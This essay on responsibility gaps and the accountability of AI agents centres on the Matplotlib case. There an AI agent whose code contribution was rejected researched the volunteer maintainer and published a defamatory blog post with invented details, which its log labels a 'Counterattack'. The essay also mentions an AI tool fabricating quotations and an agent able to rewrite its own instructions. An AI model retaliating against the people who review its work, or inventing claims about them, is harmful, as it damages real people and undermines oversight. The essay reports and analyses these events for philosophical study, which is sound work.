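# Responsibility gaps and whether AI agents can answer for what they do in public life

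## Responsibility, accountability and delegation

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with little human supervision. Such agents can, for example, publish text, make phone calls, file work orders and open cryptocurrency wallets, as the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi wrote in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (Undark, March 2026). When an agent does harm, people look for someone to hold responsible, but philosophers disagree about whether someone always is. A responsibility gap is, roughly, a case where it seems fitting to hold someone responsible to some degree but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible to that degree. Whether AI agents create such gaps bears on which decisions people may delegate to them at all.

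### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. The change replaced one function call with a faster one in three places and cut the operation's running time by 36%. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, closed the request. Matplotlib's maintainers want every new contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the task was also labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark easy work for newcomers.

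The agent then searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It put the post on a public blog and linked to it from the closed request. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a fiefdom. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it also presented invented details as fact. *Two Hours of War* (2026), Rathbun's log of the episode, files the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and lists lessons for next time, including that research is "weaponizable". The agent later posted an apology and went on submitting code to other projects.

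The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the whole thing a "social experiment". Shambaugh reproduced the statement in a later post. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. Most of the operator's messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and nobody read the post before it went up. After hearing how badly people took it, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

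Outsiders cannot check most of this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The best evidence that the agent acted alone is that it was active for 59 hours without a break, with the attack coming about eight hours in, and that it researched and wrote too fast for a person. This evidence is only suggestive, because an operator could have sent instructions at any point during that time. But anyone with a computer can set up the arrangement the operator described, so the questions it raises do not depend on whether this operator told the truth.

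### What "responsible" can mean

The question "Who was responsible for the post?" can mean at least five things, and people who argue about AI agents often answer different versions of it.

One sense of responsibility is causal. The agent's actions caused the post, and so did the operator's decision to run the agent. In a thin sense, so did Shambaugh's decision to close the request, since without it there would have been nothing to retaliate against. Nobody thinks this makes him responsible in any sense that matters, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility. For example, if a running child knocks someone into a vase, that person breaks the vase but is not to blame for it.

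Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame. Shambaugh's odds matter here because blame depends on whether the operator ordered the attack. An operator who did is to blame for a smear, just as if they had typed it. If the operator merely left the agent to itself, they are to blame at most for carelessness, which may seem minor compared with what Shambaugh suffered.

A person is answerable for something when others can properly ask them for their reasons, whether or not any blame is due. Shambaugh can properly ask the operator why they let an agent publish blog posts without an editor. He cannot get the reasons for the post itself from the operator, who claims not to know why the agent wrote it. The agent generated many reasons: code should stand on its merits, the volunteer had made the same kind of change himself, and public records matter. Whether generating reasons amounts to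 answering for an act is one of the harder questions in the subject.

In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) describes a pluralist school which holds that there are separate kinds of responsibility, and that one can be present in a case where another is missing. For example, a full explanation of how a harm came about does not give the victim redress. Some pluralists also recognise attributability, which applies when an act reflects a person's character and so is open to appraisal, even if the person owes nobody an explanation.

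Liability is a legal duty to pay, to repair or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. A computer science professor whom Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *No One to Blame* drew a comparison with a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner. Where the law makes owners strictly liable, even an owner who took every care has to pay.

Accountability, the remaining sense, needs more room, because it involves a second party. Before that it helps to see what blame requires.

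### When blame is fitting

Philosophers broadly agree on three conditions, though they quarrel about how to understand each of them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set them out as follows:

- **Moral agency.** The one who acted can recognise moral reasons and act on them. An adult who pulls a cat's tail meets this condition and a toddler does not.
- **Control.** They performed the act or caused the outcome. A passenger asleep in the back seat is not to blame for the driver's speeding.
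- **Knowledge.** They knew what they were doing, or should have known. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle is not to blame, and a nurse who never looked at the label is.

The idea that responsibility requires control and knowledge is old. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds a version of it in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and traces it back to Aristotle. On this view, a responsible person can understand the considerations that bear on an action and can direct their own behaviour. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish moral agents from minimal agents, which have goals and act on their own but do not understand moral reasons.

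A person can also escape blame in three standard ways. A justification is a good enough reason for breaking an obligation, as when someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because their mother needs urgent care. An excuse applies when the act was wrong but something in the situation clears the person of blame, as when a cashier empties the till at gunpoint. An exemption depends on the actor rather than the situation. A small child who breaks a confidence is exempt because the child is not yet a moral agent.

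Lack of control does not always excuse a person from blame, which is important for AI. A drunk driver may have no real control over the car when it crashes, but is still to blame because they had control earlier, when they chose to drink. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame.

The operator of MJ Rathbun is in effect pleading ignorance, which is a good excuse only if they were not to blame for being ignorant. OpenClaw, the free software that ran the agent, takes each agent's personality from a plain text file. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down, to push back against people who tried to intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. If the operator wrote the combative lines, something like the attack was foreseeable and the plea is weak. But the file also invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator claims not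 to know when some of those lines appeared. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some and the agent wrote others. Even if the agent wrote them all, the operator had set loose a system that could change its own instructions, and was not reading the changes. That looks much like a driver's decision to drink before driving, although it is less clear how much the operator is to blame for an attack that nobody had seen an agent make before.

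The agent, by contrast, causally controlled the post and had the relevant information, but its moral agency is in doubt. Most philosophers class autonomous machines as minimal agents. If the agent is only that, it is exempt from responsibility, as the child is.

So far, responsibility has meant responsibility for something already done. The word also has a forward-looking sense, in which it means a duty, such as a lawyer's responsibility to a client. Once the time for doing a duty has passed, the person who had it becomes a candidate for praise or blame. But responsibility for an act and the duty to respond to it can fall on different people. After the attack, somebody ought to have taken the post down, and that duty could fall on a person who had no part in writing it. Da Silva reports the philosopher Stephanie Collins's view that missing duties are easier to deal with than missing blame,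 because people can take on a duty to repair harm but cannot take on fault for something they didn't do.

### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned. Today authorities account to citizens instead. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Later work on AI has often borrowed this definition.

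The forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be whoever gave the actor the job, since courts judge officials they did not hire. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely providing information, but consequences need not follow every time. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries has no formal power to punish, can still get people redress.

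This sense of accountability is narrower than ordinary usage. People also call an official accountable as a compliment, and in *Two Concepts of Accountability* Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. Philosophers of responsibility often use the word to mean openness to blame. The mechanism is the useful notion for public life because people can check whether it exists.

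The Matplotlib case lacked accountability. The agent's log is unusually full and even includes the commands it ran, but Bovens says explicitly that transparency alone does not make accountability. Nobody could oblige the agent to explain itself or impose a consequence on it, short of getting the operator to switch it off. The operator did explain, but voluntarily, anonymously and only on points they chose.

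In a second episode the same week, an AI system also produced falsehoods, but this time a person with a name and a reputation took responsibility for them. The technology site Ars Technica covered the first episode, and its senior AI reporter used an AI tool that invented quotations from Shambaugh. The site admitted the error and the reporter apologised. More than 1,300 comments followed from readers who, as Shambaugh put it, knew whom to be unhappy with.

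Nguyen and colleagues apply Bovens's definition to the case and observe that the agent was the only visible actor in it. They treat being accountable as a status that institutions confer, like being a company director. Giving fluent explanations does not confer that status, just as expertise does not make someone a director. Their account of the attack relies on Shambaugh's own report, so it does not independently confirm the facts, but their point about status does not depend on such confirmation.

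### What delegation hands over

The operator did not write the post and says they did not ask for it, but they did delegate. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, so it also involves accountability for the result.

A manager can delegate a task without delegating authority, and can delegate both while remaining accountable. Suppose a clerk in a town's housing office reads applications and drafts decisions, and the head of the office signs them. The clerk has the task but not the authority to decide. If the head then lets the clerk sign, the clerk has that authority too, because the clerk's signature alone now gives a family a flat or refuses it. Yet when a refused family complains to the town council, the council summons the head, who cannot simply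 reply that the clerk did it. The head can then demand an explanation from the clerk.

When a department head delegates a task to a clerk, authority can pass to the clerk too, but this tends to add a new duty to answer without removing the old one. The clerk now answers to the head, and the head still answers to the council. Bovens describes the same pattern one level up, where a parliament delegates authority to a minister and then regularly calls the minister to account for its use. In a worse arrangement, someone formally answers for decisions but has no power to change them. Nguyen and colleagues call this "nominal responsibility".

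MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent the task of fixing bugs and a good deal of authority: separate accounts, the power to publish, and a standing instruction to respond without asking. A clerk answers to a superior, but it is hard to say what the equivalent was here. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent itself generated an argument that "the operator is responsible" is too quick a conclusion, because a boss can warn, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a line to the agent's instructions.

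Shambaugh calls the comment confused, and it fails as a defence of the operator. An operator can switch an agent off, and so has more control over it than a boss has over a clerk. The comment also suggests that a boss who speaks up only after the damage bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, which seems backwards. But the comparison has some merit. A warning works on a clerk because the clerk has a job and a reputation to lose, and a clerk whose boss ordered them to smear an applicant might refuse. Tomašev and colleagues worry that present AI systems carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, without that kind of scrutiny, and that in long chains of delegation each system simply passes the harm along.

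Schiavi, who wants a named human on record for every agent, warns against "responsibility laundering", in which people who delegate to an agent may find it convenient to say that the bot did it. The warning depends on there being a responsible human to find, which philosophers dispute. They ask whether any responsibility is missing when an AI agent acts, or whether the people around it carry all of it between them. If some is missing, a second question is whether the agent itself could bear it, either as a moral agent or as a party that institutions hold to account. A third is whether there are decisions, such as a judge's sentence, that people must not delegate to an AI agent however well it would make them.

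## What a responsibility gap is

### Machines that learn

In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there can be no one who is responsible for what it does. His examples include lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and a robot dog that finds its own way of walking on deep carpet.

His starting point is an arrangement that works well for ordinary objects. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Makers hand over control of a machine in the same way. The instructions tell users what the machine will do, and as long as it does that, users control it and are responsible for the results. Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement:

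1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had suitable control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. The makers of learning machines lose this control. A programmer can read and correct a conventional program line by line, but a neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly. If the machine goes on learning in use, its surroundings increasingly shape what it does.
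3. A machine that learns in use will make mistakes, because it learns by trying things out.
4. Users often cannot supervise the machine. It may be too fast for them or have information that they lack, or supervision may cost too much.
5. So there are things these machines do over which nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks this is unrealistic because traffic control and automated diagnosis already depend on them. He concludes that we have to find a way to deal with the gap in both morality and law. He treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but his argument works better for moral responsibility, since strict liability does not depend on control.

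One of Matthias's examples is a real system that learned to recognise cancer cells in microscope images of lung biopsies. He pictures such systems at work in poor rural areas with no experienced pathologist. The programmers made the system very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms, so it reports cancer in uncertain cases. A healthy patient may then suffer needless fear, expense and upheaval. Matthias does not think the programmers are responsible for this if they made the system's limits clear, because they did the best they could by making the less dangerous error more likely. A pathologist who checked every result could take responsibility for it, but the system is meant for places that have no pathologist.

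The cancer system suits the argument less well than the lifts do. A lift that adjusts to each week's traffic may come to behave in ways its makers never foresaw. The programmers of the cancer system knew that it would raise false alarms, because they had chosen to allow them. They could not predict which patients would be affected. Matthias answers a similar point about lifts by saying that knowing how often machines fail does not settle who is responsible for a failure. But people do blame those who knowingly expose others to a risk, at least when the risk is unreasonable. The risk from the cancer system may well have been reasonable, and then it is unclear that anyone did anything wrong.

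### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used similar reasoning to argue that armies must not use certain weapons. He imagines that an aircraft directed by an advanced AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system makes no error. It understands the situation and has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

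The argument depends on the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow thinks that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. The condition also has a practical purpose, because courts cannot prosecute a war crime if they cannot identify who is responsible for it. A weapon is impermissible if it is of a kind that typically leaves nobody responsible, so a single accident is not enough to rule it out. Sparrow suggests that this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

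Sparrow then rules out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They might have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it into battle accepted the risk. And a system that learns and makes its own choices may do things that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

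The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it attacks. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer, and at some point it is not fair at all.

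That leaves the machine. Sparrow rules it out because he thinks that a being must be punishable to be responsible, and that only a being that can suffer can be punished. Since no one can be held responsible, the condition for fighting justly fails, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. An army could declare that the officer answers for whatever the weapon does, but it would risk punishing officers for things they could not control. Sparrow sees the same difficulty with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commander does not control what they do, but are too immature to be responsible for it.

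Sparrow also does not expect human approval of each strike to solve the problem for long, because combat is becoming too fast for people to keep up and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. A version of the problem arises even when a fighter pilot decides when to fire but relies on software to tell friend from foe.

The step about the officer is the weakest because it requires the weapon to choose targets in a sense that goes beyond being unpredictable, and Sparrow admits that this sense remains "somewhat mysterious". A weapon can be out of human control without choosing targets in that sense. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, mention a United Nations report that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to its operator. But a torpedo also can't be recalled once it has left the submarine, and nobody thinks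 this excuses the captain.

Sparrow's conclusion also depends on his premise that a responsibility gap is intolerable in war, where people are killing each other. He rejects the machines for that reason, while Matthias finds a gap and accepts them anyway. Anyone extending Sparrow's argument to courts or hospitals needs a similar premise, that some decisions made there are legitimate only if a person is responsible for them.

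### Three definitions

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow says precisely what separates a gap from an accident. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. So a gap must involve more than the absence of a responsible person, and later philosophers have tried to define what else it involves.

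Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives three conditions, which are meant to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. There is a responsibility gap if and only if:

1. a merely minimal agent does something;
2. no one is responsible for it; and
3. a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer define gaps by degree instead. On their account, which Da Silva quotes and builds on, a gap has two conditions. First, it seems fitting to hold one or more people to account for something to some degree, D. Second, either it is not fitting to hold anybody to account, or there are candidates but the degree to which it is fitting to hold them to account does not match D. Suppose that a harm seems to call for ten units of blame, but everyone involved deserves only six between them. Nobody can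 measure blame this way, but in this example four units are missing. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a shortfall a deficit in the "accounting books".

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) define a responsibility gap in *The risks of autonomous machines* and use the definition to argue that there are no gaps. As they restate it, a gap exists if and only if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. They count companies and states as artificial agents along with machines, because people make all of them.

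### A storm, a ferry and a false alarm

If a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, nobody thinks responsibility is missing. All three definitions give this result. A storm is not an agent, so it fails Himmelreich's first condition and is not the artificial agent that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp require. On the mismatch view, there is no gap because it does not seem fitting to hold anyone to account. This reason is less secure, since the owner may badly want someone to answer for the loss. Da Silva therefore counts only robust intuitions that someone should be responsible, and plausibly only justified ones. This excludes the storm, but people who disagree about whether a demand for blame is justified will then also disagree about whether there is a gap.

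The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* is a harder case. It capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. The assistant boatman had gone to sleep without closing the doors, and nobody had checked them. Pettit, who made the case famous in this debate, reports that the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but that the courts penalised nobody as heavily as seemed appropriate.

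On the mismatch view, there is a gap if the sinking warrants more blame than the boatman, the managers and the designers deserve between them. On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's definition, taken literally, there is no gap if any one of these people is to blame for the sinking. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that the definition could allow for degrees, which would bring it closer to the mismatch view. Himmelreich's requirement that no one is responsible also fails if the boatman is responsible for the sinking, though it might be met for something narrower, such as the company's habit of poor checking.

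The two definitions also give different results if the company is a moral agent, as Pettit thinks companies can be. Under Himmelreich's definition there is no gap, because the agent that acted is more than a minimal one. Under the two-clause definition there can still be a gap if no human is to blame, and blaming the company closes it.

In the cancer case, Himmelreich's definition compares the machine with a human pathologist who raised the same false alarm. If the pathologist had followed a sensible policy of reporting cancer when in doubt, nobody would blame them, so no blame is missing when a machine does the same. But the patient could ask the pathologist to explain the result. Himmelreich uses "responsible" broadly enough to include having to explain oneself, so there may still be a gap in answerability under his definition. The definition also requires the system to be an agent that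 forms beliefs, decides and acts, and software that sorts images fits that description only loosely.

Under the other definitions, whether there is a gap depends on whether the false alarm calls for someone to be blamed or held to account. Matthias thinks it does, whereas Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would treat it either as a blameless accident or as the fault of the people who designed or approved the system. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* tries to make the gap harder to avoid by stipulating that the system meets every legal standard. In one variation, unconnected people built parts of it in a shared garage, so there is no company to blame either.

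Himmelreich's comparison with a human also has problems. He acknowledges that his definition seems to cover animals, so a stray dog's bite would leave a responsibility gap if nobody was responsible for the dog. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would exclude the dog because it is not artificial. They also argue that a minimal agent is better compared with a young child than with an adult. When a toddler breaks a window, people do not usually conclude that blame is missing. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed splitting the concept in two, one for cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame and another for cases where control is in the wrong place.

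The mismatch view suits AI agents best, because they usually have an operator who is to blame for something. If MJ Rathbun's operator was only careless, then on the mismatch view any further blame that the smear warrants is a gap. On an all-or-nothing definition, whether there is a gap depends on whether the operator is to blame for the post itself or only for failing to watch the agent that wrote it. The drawback of the mismatch view is that it relies on a judgement about how much blame an event warrants, and people may disagree about that.

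### Many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. The problem often arises with AI systems. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes an automated car crash to which the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, data from thousands of other drivers or several public agencies may have contributed.

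Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a responsibility gap from cases where people are responsible but hard to identify. If someone steps in chewing gum, whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. They think the ferry sinking is a more complicated case of the same kind, because several people were responsible and it is hard to find out who was responsible for what, and to what extent. In a true gap, investigation would not help because nobody is responsible.

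Pettit therefore treats the ferry as a standard example of a gap, while Lauwaert and Oimann use it to illustrate something else. Lauwaert and Oimann are right that not knowing who is to blame is different from no one being to blame. But although several people were responsible, their shares may not add up to the responsibility that the disaster warrants. An investigator who knew everything about the ferry could still find that each person had made only a small mistake, which the mismatch view would count as a gap.

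Gaps can also arise when few people are involved and it is clear what each of them did. Pettit imagines an employee-owned firm where a committee of three has to decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. The cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes on each of three issues: whether the danger is serious, whether the measure would work and whether the staff can afford the cut.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Can staff afford the cut? | Would this member cut pay? |
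|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | The cut goes ahead |

Each member thinks one requirement is not met and so opposes the cut, but the committee imposes it because every requirement passes when voted on separately. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Employees who feel wronged can see in the minutes how everybody voted, yet each member can reply that their own votes amounted to a no. One could still blame the members for using a rule that can produce decisions none of them wants, particularly if they knew that it could, but that charge may be weak if they had good reason to adopt the rule. The case involves no machines or unpredictable learning, so any puzzle it raises is not special to AI.

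Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call cases like this "responsibility voids" and classify them by whether the missing condition is causal, epistemic or normative. Himmelreich uses "void" more narrowly, for the mere fact that no one is responsible, so a storm leaves a void but not a gap.

### Other gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who speak of the responsibility gap are running together at least four problems:

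- **Culpability.** Something goes wrong, such as an avoidable crash of an automated car, and everyone who might be to blame has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap that concerned Matthias and Sparrow. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that companies and bureaucracies produced it long before machines could learn.
- **Moral accountability.** People become less able to explain their own conduct to each other, as when a doctor who relies on diagnostic software cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. What they call moral accountability is close to answerability.
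- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation of what a public body has done. When an office automates its decisions, discretion moves from the caseworker, whom an applicant can meet, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. Virginia Eubanks, in her book *Automating Inequality*, describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.
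- **Active responsibility.** The people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a manager may sincerely believe that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern, or a soldier may know the laws of war but lack the training to use a new weapon within them.

The philosopher John Danaher adds a retribution gap. People who suffer harm tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Robots will cause a growing share of harm, but they are unlikely to deserve punishment, and often their makers will not deserve it either. People will then want to punish someone but find no suitable target, which may tempt them to pick a scapegoat.

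Da Silva thinks that most of these problems are distinct from the mismatch between the responsibility that seems due and the responsibility that anyone bears, mainly because they have different causes and need different remedies. A welfare office could improve its public accountability by making its software fully explainable, and there might still be no one to blame for a wrongful refusal. The retribution gap differs because it comes from a frustrated desire to punish. A homeowner may want to punish someone after a storm even though there is no responsibility gap, and the victim of a real responsibility gap may want only an apology.

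Even when kept separate, the mismatch can involve more than blame. Da Silva allows that the missing person may be someone who can properly explain or apologise, so his definition can also cover part of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability. They object that studying one gap at a time gives a distorted picture, because the gaps affect each other. For instance, engineers have less reason to take care if they know that nobody can blame them. Da Silva can accept this, because it is a claim about cause and effect. Better training might make the engineers more careful, and so prevent some harms, without making anyone responsible for the harms that still occur.

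## Whether such gaps exist, and whether they are bad

Many philosophers deny that AI leaves gaps in responsibility. Some think the supposed gaps are really accidents or cases of carelessness. Others think plenty of people are responsible, though not in the sense of being to blame. Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but consider them harmless or even useful.

### Accidents and earlier choices

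Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people see responsibility gaps because they make two mistakes. One is to assume that a terrible outcome always calls for blame. If a careful driver crashes because the sun shone in her eyes, the crash is an accident, however much harm it does. The other is to look for blame only at the moment of the harm. Somebody may be to blame for an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is. Someone who sabotages another person's car may also be to blame for the crash that follows, even though the other person did the damage.

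They apply this to people they call enablers, such as the designers, manufacturers and regulators of a machine. Suppose a factory machine fails and injures a worker because the safety officers never introduced crucial precautions. The staff on duty have an excuse, because the precautions were not their job, but the safety officers do not. Similarly, nobody is driving when a self-driving car hits someone, but its engineers may have been negligent long before. Enablers are easy to overlook because they are usually nowhere near the accident.

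Pettit worries that people could use responsibility gaps as a loophole, by setting up an organisation or a machine to do wrong on their behalf. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who did this on purpose would be to blame for it, so the loophole does not exist. The reply works less well for people who plan nothing wrong but prefer not to check what their organisation or machine does. MJ Rathbun's operator may be to blame for not checking, but possibly less than the smear warrants.

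Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily used their control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. Rathbun's operator, who told the agent not to ask, clearly meets the first condition, but what they stood to gain from a "social experiment" is less clear. A rule like this can assign responsibility to people without showing that they deserve all the blame.

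Someone who believes in gaps can accept that many supposed gaps are accidents or cases of earlier carelessness, and still maintain that some real ones are left over. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore also argue that the very idea of a gap is incoherent. By their definition, a gap requires that blame is fitting although nobody can be blamed. Leaving aside companies that may themselves be to blame, the argument runs:

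1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. So there are no cases where blame is fitting but impossible.

The second step is open to doubt, because a bankrupt borrower seems to have a reason to repay a lender even though they can't. The argument also has less force against the mismatch view, on which a harm seems to warrant more blame than anyone deserves. Someone can hold that view without believing there is a reason to assign the remaining blame to somebody.

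### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the problem in these cases is a lack of control. On their definition, an agent has a control gap exactly when its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or emulate. Moral control is the responsiveness to moral reasons that makes someone a moral agent. A machine without this ability can emulate it by behaving as if it responded to moral reasons.

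A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he gets into the car, because alcohol has dulled his judgement and reactions. He exposes other people to an unacceptable risk whether or not he hits anyone. A machine can likewise have a control gap for years without causing an accident.

How much control an agent needs depends on how much risk others should have to accept from it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the standard may be higher for machines than for people, because people may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not similar flaws in a machine if they aren't intrinsic to it. They therefore reject some critics' reading that a machine is fit for use once it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

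They conclude that there is a duty to prevent or close control gaps. If the agent is a machine that is not a moral agent, its enablers have this duty. The enablers could in principle turn the machine into a moral agent. More realistically, they can make sure the people working with it understand it well enough to step in, or build in safety barriers, such as software that caps the financial risks an employee can take. Regulators can also restrict where a machine operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

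By this standard, Rathbun had a control gap. It could publish attacks on named people, and nothing reliably made it behave as if it cared about the reasons against doing so. The operator could have narrowed the gap by reading posts before they went up or by not giving the agent a blog. Identifying a control gap is more useful than deciding who is to blame, because it can be done before anyone is harmed and it suggests what to do. The title of Kasar's 2025 paper, *There Is a Problem, but Not a Responsibility Gap*, would fit this position.

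But control gaps do not fully replace responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty and are in principle to blame. That doesn't seem to follow, because the enablers may have an excuse too. Before the attack on Shambaugh, even a careful operator might not have foreseen that an agent fixing bugs would research a volunteer's past and publish an attack on him. In that case there would be a control gap and a victim, but nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the attack a blameless accident, but anyone who thinks that a smear differs from a crash caused by the sun will still feel that something is missing.

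### Answering without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI does harm, there are too many responsible people and not too few. By "responsible" he means answerable. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if:

1. they caused it or contributed to causing it (the causation clause); and
2. they had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm (the obligation clause).

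Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because neither clause requires the person to have done anything wrong. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, the sorrow people feel when they themselves have brought about something terrible. Kiener argues that the driver is responsible because he caused the death and, like every driver, had an obligation to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can therefore demand an answer. The answer may be short, perhaps that he did his best and could not have prevented it, but he owes it to them even if they already know the facts.

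Strict answerability allows a defence, unlike strict liability in law. The driver owes an explanation, and he can use it to show that he took care and does not deserve blame.

Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The lorry driver does not endorse any reason for hitting the child and has no grounds to drive differently in future, so Shoemaker concludes he is not answerable.

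Kiener's argument for the stricter view builds on a claim by the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what they have reason to do, even with a good justification, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.

The lorry driver took every precaution he should have, but the child still died. Kiener asks what the next best thing is that the driver can do now. The driver must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would be callous and would add disrespect to the parents' loss. Answering the parents shows that he takes their claim on him seriously. Kiener thinks strict answerability best explains why the driver must respond this way, but he does not regard the argument as conclusive.

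The argument is most vulnerable where it extends Gardner's claim, which concerns people who didn't do what they had reason to do. The driver did everything his obligation required, so Kiener has to count him as failing in another sense, because his precautions did not achieve their aim. A critic could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents but attribute this to decency, since a witness might also owe them an account and nobody would call the witness responsible. Kiener can reply that a witness only reports what happened, while the driver has to speak for his own conduct.

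Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. When an autonomous lorry hits a pedestrian, the people who contributed may include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and whoever was using the lorry. All of them had some obligation to guard against such accidents. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a vehicle on clear roads but occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither would have caused a crash alone, but one foggy day together they cause one.

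Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash. He agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that responsibility is not like a pie, where more people means smaller slices. A minor contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but does not remove it. Kiener excludes people whose work played no part in the harm. Suppose Dan's settings make the vehicle speed up, and Carol's backup system would have done the same if his settings hadn't. Only Dan would then be answerable, because the backup never took effect.

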